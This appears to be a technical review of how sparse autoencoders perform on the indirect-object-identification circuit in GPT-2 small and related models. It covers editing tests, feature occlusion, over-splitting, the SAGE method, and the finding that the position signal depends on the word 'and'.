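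The sufficiency and necessity tests need only a reconstruction, so they apply to SAEs unchanged. Task SAEs did well on both tests, but full-distribution SAEs did not, probably because IOI prompts are such a small part of what they have to reconstruct. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues were less positive about the task SAEs, calling their approximation significantly but not catastrophically worse than the supervised one. Most task SAEs recovered more than 80% of the logit difference that mean ablation removes, with fewer than 25 features active at a time, compared with three for the supervised dictionaries.

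### Editing with unlabelled features

Suppose we want to change the indirect object from Mary to Anna. Let $a_s$ be a head's activation on the original prompt, and $a_t$ its activation on the same prompt with Anna in Mary's place. The SAE reconstructs both. Let $F_s$ be the set of features active in the first reconstruction, with coefficients $\alpha_i$, and $F_t$ the set active in the second, with coefficients $\beta_i$. Makelov and colleagues look for the set $R$ of features to remove and the set $A$ of features to add that bring the original activation closest to the target:

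$$\min_{R\subset F_s,\ A\subset F_t,\ |R\cup A|\le k}\ \Big\|\,a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i-a_t\,\Big\|_2^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $k$ limits how many features can change. No known method efficiently finds the exact best sets when many features are active and $k$ is large, so Makelov and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which picks one change at a time.

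The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this works. The head's output was (8.2, 2.9) with Mary and (4.3, 4.8) with Anna. Suppose an SAE with a bias of (4, 2) reconstructs them from these features:

| | Active with Mary | Active with Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (3, 0.2) | – |
| Feature 2 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) |
| Feature 3 | – | (−1, 2) |

The squared distance between the two outputs is 18.8. Removing feature 1 reduces it to 5.2, adding feature 3 to 8.4, and removing feature 2 to 15.7, so the greedy algorithm removes feature 1 first. The best second change is adding feature 3, which reduces the distance to 0.02. These two changes are also the best pair in this example, but the greedy algorithm may not always find the best pair, so a poor score can partly reflect the search instead of the features.

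An edit could get close to the target by replacing the whole activation, so closeness alone doesn't show that the SAE separates the attributes IO, S and Pos. For example, if an SAE had a separate feature for every combination of the three, swapping its one active feature would give an almost perfect edit.

To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of feature $i$ is

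$$\text{weight}(i)=\frac{(f_i u_i)^\top(\hat a-b_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat a-b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2}$$

where $f_i$ is its coefficient. The weights of all active features sum to 1. A single weight can be negative or greater than 1, but nearly all of them fall between 0 and 1 in practice. The edit's magnitude is the total weight of the features it removes. In the example, feature 1 has a weight of 12.2/17, or 0.72. The supervised vector for Mary, (3, 0), has a weight of 12/17, or 0.71, so the SAE's edit is about as targeted as the supervised one. A feature for the combination "Mary, John, IO first" would have a weight of 1.

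The smallest useful value of $k$ is 2, which allows one feature to be removed and another added. This is the fairest comparison because a supervised edit also swaps one vector for another. The score is again edit accuracy, which is how often the model's prediction agrees with the true patch.

The test favors SAEs in two ways. It selects features separately for each prompt, so the name Mary can correspond to different features in different prompts. It also uses the target activation to select them, which a person steering a model usually wouldn't have, and anyone who did have it could patch it in directly. A good score therefore shows that the dictionary contains the features needed for an edit, but not that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

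### Choosing features by their F1 score

Makelov and colleagues call the procedure above interpretation-agnostic. They also ran an interpretation-aware version, which chooses features by how well they match the attribute being edited. To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, it removes the $k/2$ features active on the original prompt that best match "IO = Mary" and adds the $k/2$ features active on the target prompt that best match "IO = Anna".

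The F1 score measures the match. It combines precision, the share of a feature's active prompts that fit the description, with recall, the share of the prompts fitting the description on which the feature is active:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose Mary is the indirect object in 40 prompts of a test set, and a feature is active on 50 prompts, including 36 of those 40. Its precision is 36/50 = 0.72, its recall is 36/40 = 0.9, and its F1 score is 0.8. Makelov and colleagues use an F1 threshold of 0.8 in most of their evaluations. To reach it, a feature needs both precision and recall of at least 2/3.

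The score ignores how strongly a feature is active. If a feature is slightly active on every prompt and strongly active only when Mary is the indirect object, it gets a low score for "IO = Mary", although its coefficient identifies her well. The score can also be too high for common properties. IO comes first in about half of all prompts, so a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "IO comes first". Its F1 score is therefore 0.67, although it carries no information about the order.

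### Results with vanilla SAEs

In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues tested only vanilla SAEs, the standard type with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Task SAEs of this type could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. These edits had to change more features than edits with the supervised dictionary did, and the most successful ones removed more weight, though they didn't overwrite the reconstruction entirely. For S, the results were mostly too noisy to interpret because the model's prediction seldom depends on the S name, except at the name movers' queries, where the SAE features failed.

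Full-distribution SAEs did much worse. Edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect, and at some locations changing 32 wasn't enough. The total weight removed often approached 1, which means the edit replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed.

With so much freedom in the choice of features, even a poor dictionary might produce passable edits. To check, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose feature directions stayed frozen at their random starting values, so that training could change only when each direction was used. Their edits were much less accurate than those made with ordinary task SAEs, so the ordinary SAEs' good results depend on directions learned from the data.

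The full-distribution SAEs fared less well against the same control, performing about as well as the frozen SAEs. Their directions, learned from 250 million activations on web text, were no more useful for editing IOI attributes than random directions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the frozen SAEs still had encoders trained on IOI prompts. But it suggests that the full-distribution SAEs had found little of the structure that matters for control in this task.

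### What changed in the conference version

For the conference version, Makelov and colleagues added two newer architectures, gated and TopK SAEs. In a vanilla SAE, one calculation determines both whether a feature is active and how large its coefficient is. A gated SAE determines these separately. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation, setting the rest to zero. Makelov and colleagues set this number to three for the editing test, to match the three active vectors in the supervised dictionary.

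At $k = 2$, vanilla SAEs remained markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries, but Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with them, most clearly in the interpretation-agnostic version of the test. The TopK SAEs were trained without labels and used as few active features as the supervised dictionary, yet swapping only one of their features for another changed the model's predictions about as reliably.

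One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty makes a vanilla SAE's coefficients too small. Take a single feature at right angles to all the others, and suppose its true length in an activation is $r$. With coefficient $c$, it contributes

$$(r-c)^2+\lambda c$$

to the loss. The minimum is at $c=r-\lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the feature by $\lambda/2$. Subtracting Mary's feature would then leave some of Mary behind, and the Anna added in her place would be too weak. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and gated SAEs were designed to avoid the problem. Makelov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

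Besides changing the architecture, they trained for 2,000 epochs with a more elaborate schedule that reset dead features twice, and saved each SAE at 14 points during training. In the preprint, they had chosen an SAE for each location by its sparsity and by how much of the logit difference its reconstructions preserved. For the later experiments, they paid more attention to how well an SAE controlled the model, which favours the SAEs in a test of control. These changes can't explain the whole difference, though, because the vanilla SAEs in the new comparison went through the same training schedule and still did worse.

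The favourable result covers edits to IO in the name movers' outputs and to Pos in the other cross-sections, but not edits to S. More importantly, all the gated and TopK SAEs in this comparison were task SAEs. The only full-distribution SAEs that Makelov and colleagues tested on IOI were vanilla, so the newer architectures may or may not help there.

Their closest evidence comes from the "really loved both" task described in the previous section, in which a small model has to retain an animal and a sport. They trained TopK SAEs on the same children's stories as the model, with 8,192 or 16,384 features and either 32 or 64 active at a time. Changing between two and eight features didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised edits. Eight is a small share of 64 active features, so changing more might have worked better, but a supervised edit needs only one swap.

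The type of training data seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. In a small experiment on the greater-than task, Makelov and colleagues trained vanilla SAEs, the weakest architecture, on a narrow set of task prompts with start years between 1701 and 1720. They used these SAEs to edit the start year in the outputs of seven attention heads. When they swapped only two features, the model's prediction matched that of the true patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% without intervention.

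Training a task SAE doesn't require labels, but it requires thousands of prompts for a task that somebody has already identified. Most researchers who train SAEs want a single dictionary that covers behaviours nobody has identified yet, and the IOI results are much less encouraging for that purpose.

### What the features respond to

Makelov and colleagues also gave each feature the candidate description with the highest F1 score. The candidates included single IO and S names, Pos, combinations of a name and an order, the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of up to ten names (30 for the full-distribution SAEs).

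Many features scored above 0.8, and their descriptions fit the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Duplicate-token heads had features for the repeated name. Features for the order of the names appeared in the induction heads' outputs, the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers' queries. Those for the IO name were in the name movers' values and outputs.

The features also added some detail to the hand-mapped circuit. The duplicate-token heads in layer 0 had almost only features for S names, while head 3.0 also had features for position. Head 7.3 was the only one with many features for gender. In the name movers, the values mostly carried names, while the keys mostly carried positions and position-name combinations. This fits the earlier finding from the supervised vectors that queries and keys match on position. These descriptions are correlational, and Makelov and colleagues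 call this part of their work exploratory.

Some features covered a group of names instead of one. A feature in the output of name mover 9.9 was active for 23 names, with an F1 score of 0.86 for the full list. Many of these names start with E, such as Elijah, Eric and Emily, but the list also includes Andrew, Dave and Keith, so "starts with E" is only a rough description. On ordinary web text, the feature was active just before words beginning with E and raised the logits of such words.

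Overlapping groups like this are common. Makelov and colleagues suggest that both types of SAE represent a name mostly through several features, each shared with a few other names. If three such features represent "Mary", an edit that removes only one leaves most of the name's representation in place. That would help explain why edits with some SAEs had to change many features.

To test whether the model relies on the features that match the descriptions, Makelov and colleagues removed features from the task SAEs according to their F1 scores. The model kept much of its performance when only features scoring at least 0.6 remained, and lost much of it when those features were removed. In a stricter experiment on the name movers' outputs, they copied only the features that met an F1 threshold from a prompt with a different IO name. The model usually predicted the new name with a threshold of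 0.6, but did so much less often with 0.7 or 0.8, so some of the information about the name must be in features that match their descriptions less closely.

The full-distribution SAEs had similar kinds of interpretable features to the task SAEs, but these features gave far less control, even when the test used the ones with the highest F1 scores. A dictionary can therefore contain features that appear to match every step of a known circuit and still be a poor tool for changing what the circuit does. For example, a feature for "IO = Mary" may be active on the right IOI prompts but carry only a small part of what the head writes about Mary.

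### Feature occlusion

In the queries of name mover 10.0, removing the S name changes the logit difference about as much as removing the IO name, but the task SAEs found features for most of the IO names and almost none of the S names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

They first checked whether they had simply trained the SAEs badly. They increased the training set to 100,000 prompts, trained for up to 6,000 epochs, and varied the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary. The table shows the share of the 216 names for which they found a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5:

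| Sparsity penalty | IO names, 1,024 features | IO names, 8,192 features | S names, 1,024 features | S names, 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced features for more than 22 of the S names. A dictionary with 8,192 features has many times more than it would need to give every IO and S name its own, so lack of room can't be the reason.

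In these queries, the supervised dictionary's vectors for IO names are slightly longer than its vectors for S names. To test whether this difference matters, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the IO vector from every activation and trained new SAEs on the result. As the fraction rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names, so they could learn the S names once the IO vectors were subtracted.

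They then built a toy model to see whether a difference in length is enough by itself. Each artificial activation is a sum $u_i+v_j$ of two vectors, one drawn at random from each of two lists. All the vectors point in random directions, but those in the first list have the average length of the IO vectors and those in the second the average length of the S vectors. SAEs trained on these sums easily found a feature for each of the longer vectors but had more trouble with the shorter ones.

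The single-feature calculation above suggests why length gives an advantage. Leaving a feature of length $r$ out of the dictionary adds $r^2$ to the loss as reconstruction error, while including it at its best coefficient adds $\lambda r-\lambda^2/4$. Including it therefore lowers the loss by $(r-\lambda/2)^2$, which grows quickly with $r$ and falls to zero when $r=\lambda/2$. But this reduction is still positive for the slightly shorter S vectors, so the calculation doesn't explain why they are almost entirely missing. The toy model doesn't fully explain it either. Its effect appears at a match threshold of F1 = 0.9 and disappears at lower thresholds, whereas in the real queries the S names were missing at a threshold of 0.5.

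Occlusion is a serious problem when using SAEs to discover a circuit. Someone with only the SAE features for these queries would conclude that head 10.0 attends to the IO name and would miss the role of the S name, even though both names affect the answer. The favourable editing results don't reveal the problem, because they leave out S.

### Over-splitting

In the queries of head 10.0, the task SAEs split Pos into ten or more features, although Pos has only two values. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same order of names, and the sets hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in how the prompts were divided.

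The splitting is unlikely to be entirely the result of the SAEs memorising accidents of the training data. SAEs retrained with different random seeds or different prompts learned Pos features that resembled the original ones more than chance would predict.

A second toy model shows that splitting can be the better solution under the SAE's own training objective. Each activation has 100 dimensions and is either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, with equal probability, plus noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The vector $\mu$ has length 2, which is long enough to separate the two groups with more than 95% accuracy. The intuitive dictionary has two features, one pointing along $\mu$ and the other along $-\mu$. An SAE with only two features learns approximately this solution when the sparsity penalty is between 1 and 3.

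The two groups account for very little of the variation, because noise contributes 100 of the activations' average squared length of 104. Two features along the same line can only reconstruct what lies on that line, so they leave an error of at least 99. An SAE with more features can also reconstruct some of the noise. Makelov and colleagues built one with 1,000 features by drawing random vectors from the same distribution as the data. Any given activation resembles a few of these vectors by chance, and using them reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-feature one at every penalty strength where the two-feature solution worked at all.

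Since the random features don't depend on any training set, the result holds even with unlimited data. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many features on the toy data, the SAEs also learned solutions with many active features. The real queries may contain less unstructured noise, so the toy model shows how over-splitting can happen but doesn't prove that it happened this way in GPT-2 small.

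Over-splitting can sharply lower a feature's F1 score but may do no harm in the interpretation-agnostic editing test. A feature that is active on a tenth of the prompts where IO comes first, and on no others, has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.18, far below the 0.67 of a feature that is active on every prompt. In the editing test, if one Pos fragment is active on each prompt, the search can swap it for a fragment from the target prompt. But switching off the position signal in general would require finding all the fragments.

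Makelov and colleagues don't regard over-splitting as proof that an SAE has failed, since a two-valued attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activations, however natural it seems to people. But the supervised dictionary shows that one pair of Pos vectors is enough to edit the order of the names. The SAE's ten or more features may describe these queries accurately, but they make the computation look more complicated than it needs to be.

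### SAGE and residual-stream SAEs

The tests so far require the hand-mapped circuit to decide where to intervene and a separate SAE for every query, key, value and output. *SAGE* removes both requirements, so researchers can use it to test large published SAEs.

It finds the cross-sections for an attribute with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. The procedure runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. For each connection $e$ between two attention heads, it estimates how much patching the connection would change the logit difference $L$:

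$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\tfrac12\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

The gradients give the effect of a small change, and multiplying them by the actual difference estimates the effect of the full patch. One forward and one backward pass on each prompt cover every connection in the model, whereas ordinary patching needs separate runs for each connection. *SAGE* averages the estimates over 250 pairs, keeps the strongest 300 connections in GPT-2 small, and separates those that raise the logit difference from those that lower it. Because the estimates are approximate, it then mean-ablates growing subsets of each group, keeps the subset with the largest effect, and discards groups whose effect is too weak.

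The second change lets a few residual-stream SAEs replace dozens trained on individual heads. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of everything earlier layers have written, so its features should include whatever an important head contributed. To reconstruct one head's output, *SAGE* computes the dot product of that output with each feature active in the residual stream. It keeps the features whose dot product is at least the average, then fits their coefficients to the output by least squares.

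For IOI, *SAGE* compared two published SAEs for GPT-2 small, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000, against a supervised dictionary. The supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity, and its edits succeeded more than 90% of the time in every group of cross-sections. This is good evidence that the earlier success of supervised dictionaries didn't depend on Wang and colleagues' choice of heads. (The supervised dictionaries here are slightly more flexible, since each vector's coefficient can vary from prompt to prompt.)

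The larger SAE reconstructed the activations better than the smaller one, but both were worse than the supervised dictionary. Both SAEs also did badly at editing, especially for S and name order, where changing even 16 features had no significant effect on the model's predictions. The larger SAE did somewhat better at editing IO in one group of cross-sections. These results agree with what Makelov and colleagues found for their full-distribution SAEs.

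The earlier tests revealed little about edits to S. *SAGE* fills this gap by editing S in a different set of connections. The edit seems to weaken the signal that inhibits the repeated name, and it makes the model predict a general word such as "the". The metric can therefore detect a successful edit to S, but the SAEs didn't produce one.

Some of the failure could come from the reconstruction method. A residual-stream SAE learned to reconstruct the whole stream, but *SAGE* uses it to reconstruct one small contribution to that stream. The coefficients come from least squares rather than the SAE's encoder, so they can be negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. If the method selects many features for each head, changing 16 of them may also be too small a change to matter. However, Makelov and colleagues found a similar weakness in SAEs trained directly on the heads.

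*SAGE* repeats the tests on an induction task, in which GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, and Gemma-2-2B have to continue a pattern of names from earlier in the text. Supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity in all three models, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs did consistently worse, though larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones.

The SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B. In the one group of cross-sections where edits mainly changed the model's predictions, changing 16 features succeeded between 40% and 50% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit. Changing only two features succeeded on 25% of prompts with the 65,000-feature dictionary and about 5% with the 16,000-feature dictionary. The larger dictionary seems to contain features that correspond more closely to individual names.

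## Ablating SAE features in attention outputs: what the position signal in IOI is

Makelov and colleagues tested whether they could edit known attributes using SAE features. Researchers can also use an SAE to look for unknown attributes, by removing its features one at a time and working out what the important ones respond to. For IOI, this method gave a more specific account of the position signal, whose content Wang and colleagues had left unclear.

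### An early test in Pythia-410M

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of SAE features on IOI in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on about 7 million residual-stream activations from layer 11 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model, using general text that was not chosen to suit IOI.

They started with a base sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and a target sentence in which Vanessa replaced Bob. They ran the model on both and computed the SAE's coefficients at every token position. Then they ran the base sentence again and moved a chosen set of features $F$ to their values from the target sentence:

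$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j\in F}\big(\bar c_{i,j}-c_{i,j}\big)f_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $c_{i,j}$ and $\bar c_{i,j}$ are its coefficients on the base and target sentences. If the chosen features carry the indirect object's name, the model should now predict what it predicts for the target sentence. Cunningham and colleagues measured the remaining difference between the two predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

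To choose the features, they adapted the circuit-search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. They ranked the features by their effect on the KL divergence, averaged over 50 IOI examples. $F$ consisted of the first $k$ features in this ranking. They ranked the directions from principal component analysis (PCA) in the same way. PCA finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as possible.

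Cunningham and colleagues had to patch fewer SAE features than PCA directions to reach the same KL divergence, and the total change to the activations was smaller. Their claim that SAE features locate the behaviour more finely rests on this comparison. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

Patching every feature still wouldn't reproduce the target activation, because it would replace the base sentence's reconstruction with the target's but leave the base sentence's error term in place. In the experiment, SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the lowest KL divergence they could reach was correspondingly higher.

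This test can't confirm the hand-mapped circuit, because that circuit was mapped in a different model. It also provides no information about the position signal, because the base and target sentences have their names in the same order and repeat the same name.

### SAEs on whole attention layers

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. They used activations from OpenWebText, so these are full-distribution SAEs. Most have 24,576 features, while those for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152.

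Each head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors is a vector $z_j$ of 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues took the 12 vectors from a layer, before the model multiplies them by the heads' output matrices, and joined them into one vector of 768 numbers. An SAE for the whole layer can also learn features that several heads produce together, unlike the separate SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained for each head.

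Joining the vectors end to end keeps track of which numbers came from which head. A feature's direction $d_i$ therefore splits into 12 slices, $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,12}$, and the length of each slice shows how much of the feature belongs to that head. Kissane and colleagues define the share of head $k$ as

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_{j}\|d_{i,j}\|_2}$$

For example, if a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, those heads' shares are 0.57 and 0.43. This weight-based head attribution depends only on the SAE's weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

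A second method, which Kissane and colleagues call direct feature attribution, works on individual prompts. It splits a feature's activation, before the ReLU and without the bias, into the sum $\sum_j w_{i,j}^\top z_j$, with one term for each head's contribution. Here $w_{i,j}$ is the part of the feature's encoder direction that applies to head $j$'s output $z_j$. With the attention weights held fixed, each $z_j$ is itself a sum over earlier positions, so each head's contribution can be split further by the word it came from.

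Head attribution helped Kissane and colleagues tell apart two induction heads in layer 5. The features of head 5.1 mostly responded to repeated sequences of two or more tokens, whereas head 5.5 also responded after a single repeated token. Experiments without the SAE supported this. In real text with a longer repeated sequence, they changed the earlier token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token after the match in the earlier text fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. An IOI prompt typically repeats only the name, not the word before it, which may be why the hand-mapped circuit includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1.

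### Three features that depend on "and"

Wang and colleagues had already traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. They didn't investigate how the induction heads produce the signal.

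Kissane and colleagues therefore looked at the attention output of layer 5 at S2, the second occurrence of the repeated name. They wrote it as a sum of SAE features plus the error term, then set one feature at a time to zero and measured the logit difference. Because they kept the error term, the model behaves normally until a feature is removed, so poor reconstruction can't cause the drop in logit difference.

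Hundreds of features were active at S2 on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison. Kissane and colleagues looked briefly at the texts that activate these three features most strongly. All three respond to repeated tokens, but they differ in where the earlier occurrence stood:

- Features 7515 and 27535 respond when it came before "and". They matter most in prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to".
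- Feature 44256 responds when it came after "and". It matters most in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to".

The same three features stood out when Kissane and colleagues patched only the path from each feature to the values of the S-inhibition heads, which is the route the hand-mapped circuit predicts.

Kissane and colleagues found similar features in other layers without looking for them. Layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, has two features for repeated tokens that came before "and", one of them limited to names. Layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0, has a feature for repeated tokens that stood next to "and" or "or". The texts that activate it most strongly include ordinary words such as "tablets", so the model seems to use this signal outside IOI too. They also note that Ge and colleagues, who trace features through linear graphs,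 found "and" features in IOI.

Head attribution suggests that the three layer 5 features come mainly from head 5.5, and the hand-mapped circuit offers a simple explanation for two of them. An induction head attends from S2 to the token after S1. In "When John and Mary", that token is "and", so head 5.5 could read the signal directly. In "When Mary and John went", the head attends to "went", and it is less obvious how information about "and" gets there. The attention pattern looks like induction in both cases, so a map made of whole heads would give head 5.5 the same role on both prompts, even though its output differs.

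These results are consistent with the poor performance of full-distribution SAEs in the editing tests. Removing a feature reduces the logit difference even if that feature carries only part of the position signal, whereas an edit has to replace enough of the signal to change the model's prediction. The ablations therefore show that these features contribute to the logit difference, but not that swapping them would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. Removing features one at a time can also miss a signal that is spread over many features with small individual effects, or carried redundantly by several.

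### Two checks without the SAE

Based on the features, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that the position signal consists entirely of whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They could test this by ordinary patching.

For the first check, they built a second version of each prompt. They replaced the names with other random names, added text such as "It was a nice day" at the beginning, and added more text between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They ran the model on the original prompt, replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from the altered prompt. Relative to a baseline with these outputs set to zero, the patched run kept 93% of the average logit difference.

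The second check used the same procedure but changed only one word, replacing "and" with "alongside". This time the model kept only 43%. The table shows what each altered prompt had in common with the original:

| Property of the original prompt | Names changed and text added | "And" replaced with "alongside" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the repeated name | Changed | Kept |
| Absolute positions of the names | Changed | Kept |
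| Distance between S1 and S2 | Changed | Kept |
| Whether S is the first or second name | Kept | Kept |
| Whether S came before or after "and" | Kept | Removed |
| Logit difference kept | 93% | 43% |

The first result rules out explanations that depend mainly on the name's identity, its absolute position, or the distance between its two occurrences. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the position signal was this distance.

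The two checks together suggest that name order isn't the whole signal. Order alone could explain the first check, since the subject was still the first or second name in every altered prompt, and the model might label names as first and second without using "and". But replacing "and" with "alongside" doesn't change the order either, so if order were the whole signal, the second check should have kept about as much of the logit difference as the first. The drop is also unlikely to be just a side effect of altering the sentence, because the much larger changes in the first check had little effect.

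Kissane and colleagues repeated the second check with five other replacements. The model kept 68% of the logit difference with "plus", 47% with "with", 35% with a comma, 33% with "besides", and 29% with "including". The average over all six replacements was about 42%. The high figure for "plus" suggests that the signal may respond partly to words that join names as "and" does, but six replacements are too few to establish this.

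The evidence that the signal depends on "and" is strong, but the claim that it depends on nothing else is too strong. If "and" were the whole signal and these replacements removed it completely, little should be left to explain the remaining 43%. Some of that 43% could come from name order, a weaker response to similar words, or parts of the attention outputs that don't carry position but are lost when the outputs are set to zero.

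The two checks also never separate the order of the names from their position relative to "and". A prompt such as "After the dog and John met Mary, John gave a book to" would do this, because John is the first name but comes after "and". Patching from such prompts could show which property the signal follows.

### What labels cannot separate

The "and" finding also illustrates a limit of the supervised dictionaries. In the standard prompts, "and" joins the two names, so IO comes first exactly when S comes after "and". These two descriptions of Pos therefore select the same prompts and give the same feature vector, even with more prompts from the same templates. The reconstructions would also be identical, so both descriptions would get the same scores on the sufficiency and necessity tests. Edit accuracy would be the same too, because swapping the two names in a counterfactual prompt changes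 both properties together.

Adding prompts that join the names with words other than "and" would distinguish the two descriptions. Researchers could then compute a dictionary for each description and compare how well the dictionaries reproduce the model's behaviour. But they would first have to suspect that "and" matters, and nothing in the original labels or test scores suggests that it does.

An SAE trained on IOI prompts would have the same problem. It could learn a feature for one of the two orders, but the prompts that activate the feature would fit both descriptions. In ordinary web text, words repeat in many settings, with and without "and" nearby, so a reader can use the texts that activate a feature to judge which description fits better. SAEs trained on IOI prompts were better for editing, but an SAE trained on general text was more useful for discovering what the signal might be.

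*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still describes the position signal in the IOI circuit as whether the subject comes first or second. This older description leads to the same prediction as the newer one for a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store", but it becomes a problem when applied to sentences that introduce the names differently.

### How the name movers use the signal

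Kissane and colleagues also followed the signal to the next step in the circuit. They chose one route, from the output of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. Leaving out layer normalisation and a constant scale, the contribution of this route to the attention score is

$$x_{\text{attn}}\,W_{OV}^{8.6}\,W_{QK}^{9.9}\,x_{\text{resid}}^\top$$

where $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention output of layer 5 and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the position that head 9.9 might attend to. The matrix $W_{OV}^{8.6}$ describes how head 8.6 transforms what it copies, and $W_{QK}^{9.9}$ describes how head 9.9 compares queries with keys. Replacing both activations with their SAE features and error terms splits the score into contributions from pairs of features. Makelov and colleagues split attention scores in a similar way with their supervised vectors.

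Kissane and colleagues applied this to the attention from END, the last token of the prompt, to the second of the two names. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the pairwise contributions over 100 prompts. The pairs combine four layer 5 features with two residual-stream features that respond to names following "and". Three of the layer 5 features are the ones found by ablation, and the fourth is for repeated tokens that came after "and". All the pairs that include an error term together explained only about 15%.

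The sign of the effect depends on the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the pairs lower the attention score for the second name, John. This matches the role Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", the pairs raise the score for the second name, Mary. Here the head helps the name mover attend to the right name as well as avoid the wrong one, which Kissane and colleagues describe as partly "IO-boosting".

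Both effects help the model in the same way. The ratio of the attention weights on two words depends only on the difference between their scores, so raising Mary's score by some amount changes this ratio as much as lowering John's by the same amount. The name "S-inhibition" therefore describes the result correctly but covers only part of how the heads produce it.

This also adds detail to the supervised analysis, in which Pos in the queries of name mover 10.0 interacted with Pos in its keys. In head 9.9, the corresponding information in the keys seems to be that a name follows "and". This evidence is more limited than the evidence for the position signal itself, because it covers one route to one name, and Kissane and colleagues calculated the contributions of the feature pairs without intervening on each pair.

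### Where the SAEs failed

The detailed results come from layers where the SAE preserves the information that IOI needs. To find these layers, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction, without adding back the error term. They measured the logit difference and also the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The table compares the results with the SAEs' scores on ordinary text:

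| Layers | Average number of active features | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Logit difference on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | Falls noticeably |
| 1 to 6 | 15 to 20 | 78% to 90% | Stays about the same |
| 7 and 8 | 19 to 20 | 76% to 83% | Falls noticeably |
| 9 to 11 | 8 to 21 | 83% to 89% | Rises |

Loss recovered is a standard score for SAEs. It is 100% if the language model predicts text as well with the SAE's reconstruction as with the layer's original output, and 0% if it does as badly as when that output is set to zero. The score is a poor guide to performance on IOI. The SAE for layer 0 has the highest score but damages the task, while the one for layer 1 scores only 78% and preserves it. If setting a layer's output to zero is very harmful, a reconstruction can score nearly 100% and still omit something that a particular task needs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge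 that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline.

The reconstructions for layers 9 to 11 increased the logit difference, but the KL divergence was also relatively high, so they had changed the model's predictions and probably damaged part of the computation. Because a larger logit difference usually means better performance, this result could easily be mistaken for a success.

Kissane and colleagues then replaced, in a single run, all the layers that contain heads with a given role. The SAEs were good enough for the layers with previous-token heads (2 and 4) and induction heads (5 and 6). They had large errors in layer 0 and in the layers with S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) and name movers (9 to 11). The team therefore couldn't build a feature circuit for IOI that runs from the input to the answer.

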